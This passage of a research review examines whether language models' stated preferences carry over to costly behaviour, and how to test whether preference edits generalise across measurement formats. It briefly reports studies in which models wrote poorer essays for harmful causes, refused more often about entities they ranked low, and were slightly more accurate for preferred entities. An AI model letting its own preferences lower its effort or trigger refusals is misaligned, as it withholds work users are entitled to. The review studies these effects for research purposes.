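| Preferred or dispreferred outcome | Preferred | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make an effort or none | Instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | World-class | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or none | Harmful | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The instruction raised quality in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models could produce better work and the judges could recognise it. It raised the win rate to 26.8 points above chance, whereas the top of the interval for preferred outcomes is 3.6 points above chance. Any effect of the preferences is thus likely to be less than about a seventh as large as the effect of the instruction.

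Several further checks support the result. Outcomes with a larger gap in utility did not produce a larger difference in quality. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. Work done under the effort instruction easily beat the baseline, but work for preferred outcomes did not (48.6%), so the models were not already working as hard as they could. The effort instruction also made incident reports about 66 words longer, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two words.

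The poorer work for harmful causes shows that the models did not simply ignore the sentence about funding. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that models had probably learned in training to avoid, so the poorer work may be a mild form of refusal, and it doesn't show that a model's own ranking can motivate it.

The models may also not have believed that an essay could save lives. In *do llms have desires*, a LessWrong discussion of the study, a reader pointed out that it is hard to put lives at stake in a writing task and keep it realistic. One of the researchers replied that making the stakes more explicit would also give the models more cues about what the researchers wanted. Disbelief could explain the null result, although it doesn't explain why harmful outcomes in the same competition had an effect. The study also left out the most capable models because of their cost.

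### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Slama and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested behaviour that had no direct cost to the model. They measured how five frontier models ranked 72 entities that could receive donations, then looked for the same ranking in separate conversations. Pairwise choices and direct rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 within each model.

The models' advice agreed even more closely with these preferences. When a user asked which of two entities to donate to, the resulting ranking correlated with the pairwise preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.91. The donation choice agreed better, but it also looks more like the original question, which asked the model which of two entities it prefers. It therefore measures behaviour, but is not a very different method.

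Refusals are a better test because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. The researchers counted how many attempts it took to get an answer about each pair. All five models refused more often when the pair included entities they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

Preference had much less effect on accuracy. The researchers asked yes-or-no reading questions and told each model that every correct answer would help the user win money for a particular entity. Two models were more accurate for entities they preferred, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. One showed some evidence of the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. Even where the correlation was 0.64, accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5%, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. Averaging over thousands of questions removes so much noise that a tiny effect can produce a large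 correlation across entities. Reporting only the correlation would make accuracy look far more dependent on preference than it was.

The researchers also set harder tasks that required tools, from the benchmarks GAIA and Cybench, and found no reliable effect in any model. This null result is weaker evidence than Zhou and Ackerman's because the test used only the five most and five least preferred entities and, the researchers warned, could miss small effects. The researchers also reported no positive control for these tasks in the main text.

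### Fifteen choice instruments and three games

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts compared preference tests with behaviour in games. They gave three open-weight models 15 choice instruments, ten of them established in economics and psychology. In a typical question, the model chooses how to divide money between itself and someone else. The models also played three games with a scripted partner. In the public goods game, contributing tokens helps the partner more than it costs the player. In the collective-risk game, players lose money if their combined contributions are too small. In the common-pool game, they draw on a shared resource that can run out.

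The researchers described preferences in both settings with one formula (leaving out a constant that sets the scale):

$$U=\theta_m\big[(1-\theta_a)X+\theta_aY\big]-\theta_{eq}|X-Y|+\theta_{env}E$$

Here *X* is the model's payoff, *Y* is the partner's and *E* is the effect on the environment. The weight $\theta_m$ is how much money matters, $\theta_a$ is the share of that concern for the partner, $\theta_{eq}$ is the dislike of unequal payoffs, and $\theta_{env}$ is concern for the environment.

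Suppose contributing a token costs the model a net 0.6 tokens and gives the partner 0.8, and only money matters. A model with $\theta_a$ of 0.5 gains 0.5 × (−0.6) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1 in utility by contributing, so it should contribute. A model with $\theta_a$ of 0 loses 0.6, so it should keep the token. The researchers also estimated how far ahead each model planned and how often it made inconsistent choices, so that they would not mistake poor planning for selfishness.

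Without instructions about what to value, the models showed quite different preferences on the instruments and in the games. For all three, $\theta_a$ was about 0.5 on the instruments, as if they valued the partner's money as much as their own, but close to zero in every game. Concern for the environment was high on the instruments and much lower in the games, and it almost vanished for all three models in the common-pool game. Planning cannot explain the whole gap, because even in the final round, with no later decisions to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than their answers on the instruments predicted.

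Agreement was better when the researchers told the models what to value. They wrote 24 personas with different priorities, such as caring only about the environment. Across the personas with a defined target, the estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.83 on the instruments and 0.87 to 0.92 in the games. As with other persona studies, much of this agreement comes from large differences that the prompts created. Weights estimated in one game also generally matched those from another game better than weights from the instruments did, especially for money and the environment.

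Cost alone cannot explain the gap between instruments and games, because in both, the tokens were only numbers in a prompt. Games also put several goals in conflict and add a partner, and the word "game" may encourage a model to try to win. The researchers used only one wording for each game, so they could not test how much the wording mattered. Results also differed between games, so "behaviour" is too broad to count as one method. For personas told to care only about the environment, the average environmental weight was 0.99 in the collective-risk game but 0.42 in the common-pool game.

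A choice in a game also depends on what the model expects to happen, so an edit that changed a model's expectations could look like a change in what it prefers. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, address this by asking a model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then finding the costs that best explain the decision given those probabilities.

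### Whether a costly choice is decisive

Costly choice is arguably the decisive method because it can share very little with a questionnaire. Software can count coins, refusals or correct answers, so no judge has to interpret the reply and the model doesn't have to describe itself. By Campbell and Fiske's reasoning, agreement between such different methods is strong evidence of a common cause. For example, if an edit trained on A-or-B questions also changed which rooms a model visited, a habit of picking certain letters would be a poor explanation.

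The argument is much weaker when the costly choice shows no change. A method can detect a change in preference only if its loading is above zero. In Zhou and Ackerman's study, moving from the bottom third of a model's ranking to the top third raised the win rate by 1.2 points. A successful edit that moved an outcome that far might therefore raise the win rate by only about 1.2 points. Detecting such a shift with 80% power would take about 13,600 independent comparisons, and the true effect might be zero. Finding no change in effort after an edit would therefore be almost no evidence about whether the edit had worked.

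Training may explain why effort responds so little to preferences. Companies train models to do every task well whoever benefits, and Slama and colleagues suggest that this could suppress the effect of preferences on performance. The model might still act on those preferences where its training gives less guidance, such as when it decides which of two letters to read. The researchers propose comparing models with different amounts of this training. If the effect were larger in models with less of it, that would be evidence that suppression explains the null results. If the effect stayed near zero, it would be more likely that the preferences found in pairwise choices never motivated the models' work.

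A positive control also has to match the claim. If telling a model to try harder improves its score on a writing test, the test can detect better work, but it may not be able to detect a preference. For a preference edit, a closer control would be to tell the unedited model to care strongly about the target outcome and see whether its costly choices change. The personas used by Abels and colleagues come close to this, and they show that the games can detect instructed priorities. The control is still imperfect, because a model might follow an instruction about what to value in situations where a trained preference would have no effect. But if even the instruction does not change the model's choices, finding no change after the edit is not evidence that the edit failed.

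## Measuring a change instead of a level

The correlations in Campbell and Fiske's matrix do not change when every respondent shifts by the same amount. A preference edit may cause such a shift, for example by increasing support for a carbon tax equally in every trained copy of a model. To test an edit, a researcher therefore needs a matrix of changes, with a row for each method and a column for each preference. Each entry is the change in that preference as measured by that method.

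### Subtracting a control edit

Methods use different units, so the researcher divides each change by the method's standard deviation. The entry for method *m* is

$$D_m=\frac{(\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{edited}}-(\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{control}}}{SD_m}$$

The scores in the numerator are averages over the outcomes that the edit targeted, such as climate policies. $SD_m$ is the standard deviation of the method's scores over a broad list of outcomes in the unedited model. The control is another copy of the model, trained on neutral data in the same format, such as A-or-B questions about which of two words is longer. Suppose the unedited model rates climate policies at 5.0 on average, the edited copy at 8.0 and the control at 5.2. If $SD_m$ is 2.0, the entry is (3.0 − 0.2) / 2.0 = 1.4.

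The control matters because any fine-tuning can shift scores. Training on thousands of A-or-B questions might make a model's ratings more extreme, whatever the questions were about. Trials of mental training in people have a similar problem, since people often do better on a test the second time. *Cognitive training gain transfer in cognitively healthy aging* therefore counts a gain on an intelligence test that people weren't trained on only if it exceeds the average gain of people who had no training.

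A control for a language model can be very closely matched. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained copies of a model on paraphrases of sentences that had nothing to do with animals. A model instructed to love a particular animal wrote one set of paraphrases, and a model without that instruction wrote the control set. On 50 questions about favourite animals, copies trained on paraphrases by the model instructed to love dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the controls did. For owls, the difference was 3.6 points, which could be due to chance.

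An edited copy and its control start from the same model, so their "before" scores cancel and the entry depends only on the difference between the two trained copies' scores. The starting score is still useful to report because it shows how much the neutral training changed the score.

Subtracting the control removes the effects that any training in that format would have, but not a habit of answering A-or-B questions about climate as a citizens' assembly would. The control's neutral questions do not teach that habit, so only other methods can reveal it.

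### What a real change predicts

In the score equation, each method's score depends on the preference through its loading. If an edit raises the preference by $\delta$ standard deviations and changes nothing else, method *m* should move by $\lambda_m\delta$. The edit may also change the answers to one method without changing the preference. Calling that extra part the surplus, $s_m$, gives

$$D_m=\lambda_m\delta+s_m$$

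If a change is limited to the training format, there is a surplus in that format and $\delta$ is zero. A researcher cannot separate $\delta$ from the surplus using the trained method alone. A second method with no surplus of its own adds an equation without adding an unknown, so the researcher can solve for both, then use further methods to check the solution.

If no method has a surplus, dividing each method's change by its loading gives the same number for every method. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020) prove this in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation* for any treatment that affects a set of measures only through a single underlying trait. For example, if a treatment changes one measure but not another, and both have loadings above zero, the treatment cannot have acted only through the trait.

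*A dual-process model for cognitive training* similarly splits people's improvement on a trained task into two parts. One comes from a general capacity that also raises their scores on three untrained tasks. The other is specific to the trained task and corresponds to the surplus.

### Estimating the loadings

The loadings come from correlations between methods before the edit. If two methods have nothing in common except the trait, their correlation is the product of their loadings. With three methods, the other loadings cancel:

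$$\frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}}=\frac{(\lambda_1\lambda_2)(\lambda_1\lambda_3)}{\lambda_2\lambda_3}=\lambda_1^2$$

Suppose pairwise choices correlate at 0.56 with ratings and 0.60 with rankings, and ratings correlate at 0.525 with rankings. The squared loading of pairwise choice is 0.56 × 0.60 / 0.525 = 0.64, so its loading is 0.8. The loading of ratings is then 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.7, and the loading of rankings is 0.60 / 0.8 = 0.75. With more than three methods, there are more correlations than loadings, so a program finds the loadings that best reproduce all the correlations.

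Nutrition researchers call this the method of triads. They use it to estimate how well a food questionnaire, a 24-hour diet recall and a blood test each reflect what people eat, which nobody can observe directly. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* says the method assumes that each measure is linearly related to true intake and that the measures' errors are independent. It also warns that the results can be implausible. In *Validation of a Semi-Quantitative Food-Frequency Questionnaire for Dutch Pregnant Women*, one estimate for folate was 0.86, but its 95% interval ran from 0.18 to 1.00. The estimate for vitamin B12 was 1.10, an impossible value that the researchers replaced with 1.

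Preference data can cause the same problem. The median correlations that Chetvergov and colleagues found (0.73, 0.43 and 0.50) give loadings of 0.92 for choices, 0.79 for ratings and 0.54 for free text. Choices and ratings shared the same prewritten responses, so their loadings are probably too high and the one for free text too low. In Hung's study, forced choice correlated slightly positively with one ramp and negatively with the other, although the ramps agreed with each other. The formula therefore gives forced choice a negative squared loading, which is impossible, so the transfer prediction would be useless for those three instruments.

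### Two edits with the same score

The table shows two hypothetical edits. Both trained a model on pairwise choices and shifted those choices by 1.6 standard deviations. A researcher who measured only pairwise choices could not tell the two edits apart.

| Method | Loading | Edit A: change | Edit A: change ÷ loading | Edit B: change | Edit B: change ÷ loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice (trained) | 0.80 | 1.60 | 2.0 | 1.60 | 2.0 |
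| Rating | 0.70 | 1.40 | 2.0 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Ranking | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.0 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Free text | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Costly choice | 0.40 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.5 |

Edit A fits a real shift of $\delta$ = 2 with no surplus. Costly choice moved half as far as pairwise choice, as expected from a real change, because its loading is half as large.

In edit B, the four untrained methods give consistent estimates of $\delta$ = 0.5. A shift of that size should have moved pairwise choices, the trained format, by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, but they moved by 1.6. The extra 1.2, or 75% of the trained shift, is specific to that format. The edit did change the preference, but the trained test overstates the change by a factor of four.

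The estimate of $\delta$ has to leave out the trained method, because that method is the most likely to show a surplus. Averaging the last column over all five methods would give 0.8 instead of 0.5.

### Standard errors and uninformative nulls

Real changes are never this tidy. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, five edited copies and five controls give each entry a standard error of about 0.19. With a standard error of 0.2 for every method, the best estimate of the real shift is

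$$\hat\delta=\frac{\sum\lambda_mD_m}{\sum\lambda_m^2}$$

where the sums run over the untrained methods. Methods with higher loadings count for more because they respond more to the preference. The standard error of $\hat\delta$ is 0.2 divided by the square root of $\sum\lambda_m^2$, or 0.165, if the errors are independent.

For edit B, the estimated real shift is 0.5, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.82. The estimated surplus is 1.2, with an interval from 0.73 to 1.67, which clearly excludes zero. For edit A, the estimated surplus is zero, but its interval runs from −0.47 to 0.47, so even in this ideal example up to 29% of the trained shift could be format-bound. Uncertainty about the loadings would widen all these intervals.

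Testing each method's result separately could give the wrong answer for edit B. Costly choice should move by 0.2, which is only one standard error, so a significance test would detect the change about 17% of the time. The chance of detection is 24% for free text, 42% for ratings and 47% for rankings. A researcher might easily find that only pairwise choice moved significantly and conclude that the preference had not changed. The combined estimate avoids this mistake.

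A null result can still be useful if the loading is high enough. Suppose costly choice shows no change, with a standard error of 0.2. The top of its 95% interval is 0.39, which divided by the loading of 0.4 gives a $\delta$ of 0.98. This is strong evidence against a real shift of 2 but is compatible with one of 0.5. If the loading were only 0.1, the same result would allow a $\delta$ of up to 3.9 and would be no evidence against edit A either.

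### When loadings mislead

A loading estimated across outcomes describes how a method's scores differ from one outcome to another, but it may not describe how those scores change with training. Suppose a model's choices depend on its preferences, while its ratings depend on its knowledge of what people generally value. Both methods would score a reduction in poverty far higher than an asteroid strike, so they would correlate strongly and seem to have high loadings. Training that changed the preferences but not the knowledge would change the choices but not the ratings, and the test would wrongly classify this as a format-bound change.

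VanderWeele and Vansteelandt show that something similar can happen with the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a respected psychological scale with five statements. Earlier studies suggested that a single trait explains much of the variation in people's answers. In a study of 12,998 people, those in the top third of scores had 0.74 times the risk of dying within four years of those in the bottom third. When the statements were analysed separately, four gave similar ratios, from 0.72 to 0.85. The fifth, about whether people would change anything if they lived their lives again, gave 0.98. The researchers' test firmly rejected the hypothesis that the five statements were related to survival only through one trait. The same problem can arise with causes, because a factor model can fit the correlations well even if a treatment does not work through the factor.

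Training can also break an earlier relationship between measures. *Evaluating the relationship between change in performance on training tasks* describes an analysis of 699 older adults who trained their reasoning for ten hours and 698 who did not. Trained and untrained measures were positively related at the start. Training improved reasoning, but researchers found no sign that the improvement carried over to the untrained measures, so the earlier relationship would have poorly predicted the effect of training.

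VanderWeele and Vansteelandt also offer a test that needs no estimated loadings but requires at least three conditions. These could be a control, an edit trained on pairwise choices, and an edit with the same target trained on ratings. If both edits act only through the preference, the change in pairwise choices divided by the change in ratings should be the same for both. In edit B this ratio is 1.6 / 0.35, or 4.6. If an edit trained on ratings had the same real shift and a surplus of 1.2 in its own format, the ratio would be 0.4 / 1.55, or 0.26. Comparing a weak and a strong version of edit B would be a poorer check, because the surplus and the real shift might grow together and leave the ratio unchanged.

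The comparison also assumes that the methods work the same way before and after the edit. Geiser, Hintz and colleagues explain in *Structural Equation Modeling of Multiple-Indicator Multimethod-Multioccasion Data* that both the loadings and the intercepts must stay constant to compare average levels of a trait over time. An intercept is the score a method gives at a fixed level of the trait. If an edit made a model rate everything one point higher, its ratings of climate policy would rise without any change in preference. Ratings also have a ceiling, so a policy that already scores 9 out of 10 can rise by at most one point, however much the preference strengthens.

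### Preferences the edit should leave alone

A matrix of changes also needs preferences that the edit should not affect, to test discriminant validity. For an edit to climate preferences, one column could be the preference for preserving old works of art. The changes in that column should be close to zero for every method. If ratings of art rise as much as ratings of climate policy, the model has probably started giving higher ratings in general.

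The extra column can also help explain a surplus. Suppose edit B raised pairwise choices of art by 1.2, the same size as its surplus for climate, and left every other measure of art unchanged. The model may then have learned to pick whichever option sounds more public-spirited in an A-or-B question, and the surplus may have little to do with climate.

Because pairwise utilities are relative, a rise in the utility of climate policies would lower the utility of art even if the model valued art as much as before. The researcher should therefore measure the preference for art using only comparisons without climate policies.

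An edit can also cause real changes in preferences it did not target. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) trained models in two stages, the second targeting one behaviour, such as naming owls as a favourite animal. It also measured a behaviour that the second stage did not target. The untargeted behaviour never appeared after either stage alone, but after both it appeared in 25% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and the profile it was trained on. Two judge models gave rates in this range, so the result does not depend on one scorer. Other methods can help distinguish such a side effect from a habit of answering. A real side effect should change the results of several methods in proportion to their loadings, whereas a habit tied to one format should change only the results from that format.

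The main patterns, and what each supports, are:

| Targeted preference | Untargeted preferences | Best supported explanation | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| All methods move in proportion to their loadings | No change | The preference changed | Something else that affects every method |
| Only the trained method moves | No change | The change is format-bound | The other methods are too noisy or have low loadings |
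| All methods move, but the trained one moves too far | No change | A smaller real change plus a surplus | The loadings are wrong |
| Verbal methods move, but costly choice does not | No change | Stated preferences changed, but not what the model gives up for them | Costly choice has a low loading |
| All methods move | All methods move | The edit changed more preferences than intended | A general shift in how the model responds |
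| Only the trained method moves | Only the trained method moves | A general habit of answering in that format | A real but small change that the other methods missed |

The fourth pattern is easy to misread. Pairwise choices, ratings, rankings and free text are all verbal, so an edit that only changed how a model describes its preferences could move all four. If the preferences really shifted by 2, costly choice should move by 0.8, given the loadings above. A measured change of 0.0 in costly choice would therefore support the pattern with a standard error of 0.2, but not with one of 0.5.

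### Comparing changes across many copies

The entries so far are average changes. With enough trained copies, a researcher can also test whether the copies that changed most on one method changed most on another. Latent-change models do this for people, using a factor model to separate true change from measurement error. *Analyzing true change in longitudinal multitrait-multimethod studies* (Geiser, Eid and colleagues, 2010) applied Campbell and Fiske's criteria to changes estimated this way. The data covered 906 American children, whose depression and anxiety the children and their parents reported on three occasions. The children's and parents' reports agreed poorly about how each child's depression and anxiety had changed. A companion paper, *Multitrait-multimethod change modeling* (Geiser, Eid and colleagues, 2010), takes one method as a reference and compares the change it shows with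 the change the other methods show.

Such models need many respondents, which for a preference edit means many training runs. They also test whether the methods agree on which copies changed more, rather than whether the edit changed the copies. If an edit moved every copy by almost exactly 2 standard deviations, the copies would hardly differ in how much they changed, and the correlation between methods could be near zero even though the edit worked.

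### Implicit attitudes as a precedent

Psychologists have faced the same problem with implicit measures, which infer an attitude from, for example, how fast people sort words and faces. In many experiments, researchers changed people's scores on these measures in the hope of changing their behaviour. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai et al., 2019) combined 492 such studies, with more than 87,000 participants, and examined whether the changes carried over to explicit measures, such as questionnaires, and to behaviour, such as how close people sat to someone of another race.

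Procedures that directly weakened an association, for instance by showing pictures of admired Black people and disliked White people, reduced bias by an average of 0.23 standard deviations on implicit measures but only 0.10 in behaviour. Procedures in general also changed explicit measures less than implicit ones.

A smaller effect on behaviour is not in itself evidence against a real change of attitude, because such a change would produce exactly those two numbers if behaviour had a loading a little under half that of the implicit measures. Two other results are harder to explain if a single attitude underlies all the measures. Procedures that made people feel threatened changed behaviour by 0.39 but had no clear effect on implicit measures (0.05), although only six procedures contributed to that comparison. Forscher and colleagues also tested whether the change in implicit measures accounted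 for the changes in explicit measures and behaviour, and found no evidence that it did.

They offer several explanations. There may have been no theoretical reason for some of the explicit and behavioural measures to change. An unmeasured influence may have hidden the connection, or the implicit measures may have been too noisy to reveal it. Researchers in some experiments told participants to fake their results on the implicit task, which can change the score without changing the attitude. Similarly, training can teach a model new answers to one kind of question without changing its preferences. Finally, the associations behind implicit measures may have little effect on behaviour.

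The data were not enough to show which explanation was right. Across the studies, implicit measures correlated at only 0.14 with explicit measures and 0.09 with behaviour. If the measures in each pair shared nothing but one attitude, at least one of them must have correlated with that attitude at below 0.4. Most of the studies measured people only after the procedure, in a single session, and only 16.5% of the samples included a behavioural task. Even together, the 492 studies were unlikely to show whether a change in one measure should have appeared in the others.

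## Trained and prompted changes tested in other formats

Experiments on language models can avoid some of the problems that left the research on implicit attitudes inconclusive. Researchers can train many copies of one model in opposite directions and give every copy the same tests. In four recent studies, researchers changed models in one format and measured the result in another. In three of them, much of the change carried over. In the fourth, questionnaire scores and the probabilities of realistic replies changed in unrelated ways.

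### From multiple choice to free text

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, fine-tuned twelve copies of a model, one towards each side of each of six cultural values, such as individual choice against loyalty to the group. They used CDEval, a collection of 2,953 everyday dilemmas with two possible actions each, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. For testing, they held out all questions about work and family and a third of the questions on other topics.

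Each copy learned from only 219 to 254 questions, shown with the options in both orders and repeated three times. It learned to reply with the full sentence describing the action on the trained side. In one test, it had to answer with the letter A or B instead. In another, it saw no options and had to explain its view in a few sentences. A judge model rated each explanation from 1 to 7, where 7 most strongly favoured the trained side.

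On multiple-choice questions, the copies of Llama-3.1 chose the trained side 100% of the time on familiar topics and 99% on work and family. In free text, the average rating rose from 4.00 to 5.54 after 48 training steps and to 6.09 by the end. The final rating was about 70% of the way from neutral to the top of the scale, although the copies had never trained on free-text answers.

The design also has a built-in control. If the copies trained towards the high and low ends of a value score *H* and *L* on the original scale, the reported figure is

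$$\frac{H+(8-L)}{2}=4+\frac{H-L}{2}$$

A habit that training in either direction would teach raises *H* and *L* equally, so it cancels out. The final 6.09 means the two copies were on average 4.18 points apart, out of a possible 6.

Dierking and colleagues repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning, in which a separate reward model scores the answers, and varied how strongly training pushed towards the rewarded side. The share of multiple-choice answers on that side rose from 52% at the weakest setting to 92% at the strongest, and the free-text rating rose from 4.42 to 6.16.

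The citizens' assembly edit lacked this kind of test, and a habit of picking certain letters cannot explain the result. But the two formats were still similar. Training on whole sentences directly raised the probability of text that expressed the trained side. The free-text prompt also began with almost the same instructions as the training prompt, telling the model that it was answering a questionnaire about cultural values. A model that had learned to take one side whenever it read those instructions would pass this test, but it might not take that side in an ordinary conversation. Each copy was also trained only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

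### Losing and recovering the opposite side

A preference edit should change what a model favours without destroying its ability to represent other views. Dierking and colleagues tested two forms of this ability. To test steering, they told the model to answer according to a principle, such as putting individual choice first. To test recognition, they asked it which of two options matched the principle. A model passed a multiple-choice question only if it succeeded for both sides.

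After the one-sided training, they trained the same copies of Llama-3.1 again, this time only on recognition questions covering both sides:

| Measure | Untrained | Trained on one side | Then trained on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Default position in free text (1–7) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Can be steered to both sides, multiple choice | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
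| Follows the requested side in free text (1–7) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Steering failed much earlier in multiple choice than in free text. After 48 steps, the multiple-choice pass rate had dropped from 88% to 27%, while the free-text rating for following the opposite side was still 5.94. After 1,314 steps, the copies passed only 0.7% of the multiple-choice questions, but when told to argue for the opposite side in their own words, they still leaned towards it on average (4.89). GPT-4.1 mini kept following such instructions in free text through most of its training, with a drop only at the last two checkpoints.

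Some of this difference comes from the scoring, because the multiple-choice test is pass or fail and the free-text rating uses a scale. But scoring cannot explain why a model almost always picks one side's option yet argues for the other side. A researcher using only multiple choice would have greatly overstated the loss.

A model that can't tell which option expresses which value might choose the trained side out of confusion. After recognition training, the copies could identify both sides again and still chose the trained side 90% of the time, which counts against that explanation. The exception was a copy that had learned to favour the short term, which chose that side on only 35% of questions after recognition training.

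Dierking and colleagues caution that the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the recovery may come from transfer between similar tasks. The free-text figures after recognition training also exclude answers that the judge found unusable, which made up 13% of answers overall and 79% for one copy.

One-sided training doesn't always reduce recognition either. In a replication with political survey questions, recognition rose from 13% to 33% while steering fell from 46% to 31%. The untrained model was already poor at recognising the two groups' positions, so it had little ability to lose.

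### Questionnaires and realistic replies

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared a model's questionnaire scores with the probabilities it gives to realistic replies. The main questionnaire had 40 items on Schwartz's ten values. The replies came from the Value Portrait dataset, which has five prewritten replies to each of 104 real queries. In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how close the replies were to their own thinking. A reply counts towards a value, such as benevolence, if people who held that value more strongly tended to rate the reply as closer to their own thinking. A model's score for the value is the average log-probability it gives to those replies, so the model doesn't have to describe itself.

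The researchers used these measures to study instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into one that follows instructions. They took four pairs of models, each with a version before and after this training. If $a_v$ is the change in value *v* on the questionnaire and $b_v$ the change in reply probabilities, the agreement between the two patterns is their cosine:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_v a_vb_v}{\sqrt{\sum_v a_v^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_v b_v^2}}$$

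A cosine of 1 means the patterns of change are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. The mean cosine across the four pairs was −0.10, with a range of −0.30 to 0.14. Scores for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness rose clearly on the questionnaires, increasing in 11 of 12 comparisons. On the reply measure, scores rose in seven of the 12 comparisons and fell in five, and the average change was zero.

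Random noise is a poor explanation, because the changes in reply probabilities were similar across model pairs, with a mean cosine of 0.78. But the consistent change could be partly stylistic, because instruction tuning also changes how a model writes, and the probability of a prewritten reply depends on its wording as well as the value it expresses. The questionnaire and the replies had also agreed poorly before instruction tuning, with an average correlation of 0.32. Instruction tuning doesn't target a single preference, so no particular value had to change.

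Song and colleagues then told seven models to adopt a persona, such as a man or a person aged 80 or over. They compared the resulting changes in values with how the same groups differ from the average respondent in the European Social Survey, which covers 37,398 people. The table gives the cosine with the human pattern:

| Persona | Questionnaire | Reply probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.68 | −0.59 |
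| Female | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Below university level | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| University level | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Mean | 0.60 | −0.03 |

The researchers conclude that personas change questionnaire answers in the ways that human groups differ, but do not change realistic replies in those ways. The last column also suggests that every persona prompt may have changed reply probabilities in the same way, whoever it described. Men and women necessarily differ from the overall average in opposite directions, so a shared change would give one sex a positive cosine and the other a negative one of similar size. The figures for sex, politics and education fit this pattern well.

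The baseline was a model with no persona, so the results include any effect common to all personas. Comparing the male persona directly with the female one would remove that effect and might reveal a smaller difference that follows the human pattern. The mean of −0.03 therefore suggests that the human pattern was not the main effect, but it is weaker evidence that the pattern was absent.

### Recognisable questionnaire items

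Song and colleagues suggest that models do well on questionnaires because it is easy to tell what each item measures. An item about having a forgiving nature is plainly about agreeableness. A model can recognise this and answer as a good assistant or an 80-year-old would, without showing the same tendency in its other replies.

To test this, they showed models each item with the definition of a trait and asked whether the item measured that trait. They scored the answers from 0 to 1, penalizing both missed and false matches. Scores averaged 0.69 to 0.83 for four questionnaires, but only 0.09 for the realistic replies.

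They also rewrote 84 questionnaire items to make the traits less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going when others have nothing left to say. If recognition makes the answers consistent, the rewritten items should produce less consistent answers. The researchers measured consistency as the share of variation in a model's answers that depends on which trait an item targets:

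| Measure | Personality, original | Personality, rewritten | Values, original | Values, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained by the trait | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Expected by chance | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Correlation with reply probabilities | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.42 |

Consistency fell in all eight models on the personality questionnaire and in five of eight on the values questionnaire, where the average fall could be due to chance. Agreement with the reply probabilities rose for both, as expected if obvious items were part of the problem. The rewriting only partly succeeded, because models still recognised the traits fairly well (scores of 0.68 and 0.63).

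Instruction tuning seems to strengthen the effect. It raised the consistency of answers to the original values items from 0.42 to 0.61, while consistency on the rewritten items stayed at 0.45. But the comparison covered only four pairs of models, and the pattern did not appear on the personality items.

A model can recognise a question about climate policy whether it has to rate, rank or choose. Recognition is therefore a method effect that several formats can share, and agreement between them would not rule it out.

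On the reply measure, the models' scores for replies linked to the same value were no more similar than their scores for randomly grouped replies. People's ratings of the same replies did group somewhat by value, so the dataset contained some information about values. Either the models have no general values that affect such replies, or log-probability depends too much on wording to detect them. If it depends too much on wording, the measure's loading would be close to zero, and the lack of a matching change would be little evidence that the models' preferences stayed the same.

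### From stories to choices

*Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training that looked nothing like the test. Researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 short stories about people who help others with spreadsheets or emotional problems. In one set, the helpers' body language suggested that they liked spreadsheets and disliked emotional support. Another set reversed this, and a neutral set suggested no preference. The helpers never said what they liked and gave good advice on both subjects. The researchers then asked the trained models to choose between tasks in an ordinary chat:

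| Training stories | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over comforting media |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral | 43% | 36% |
| Helper likes spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper dislikes spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

Compared with the neutral stories, the stories about liking spreadsheets raised spreadsheet choices by 23 percentage points, and the stories about disliking them lowered those choices by 27 points. Although logic puzzles did not appear in the stories, the liking stories also raised logic puzzle choices by 25 points, while the disliking stories lowered them by only 4. The results also held for GPT-4.1 and for a different pair of subjects, Latin and botany.

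The stories contained no choice questions, so a habit of choosing in a certain way cannot explain this. But the experiment measured task preferences only with forced choices, so it cannot show whether ratings or free text would have changed too.

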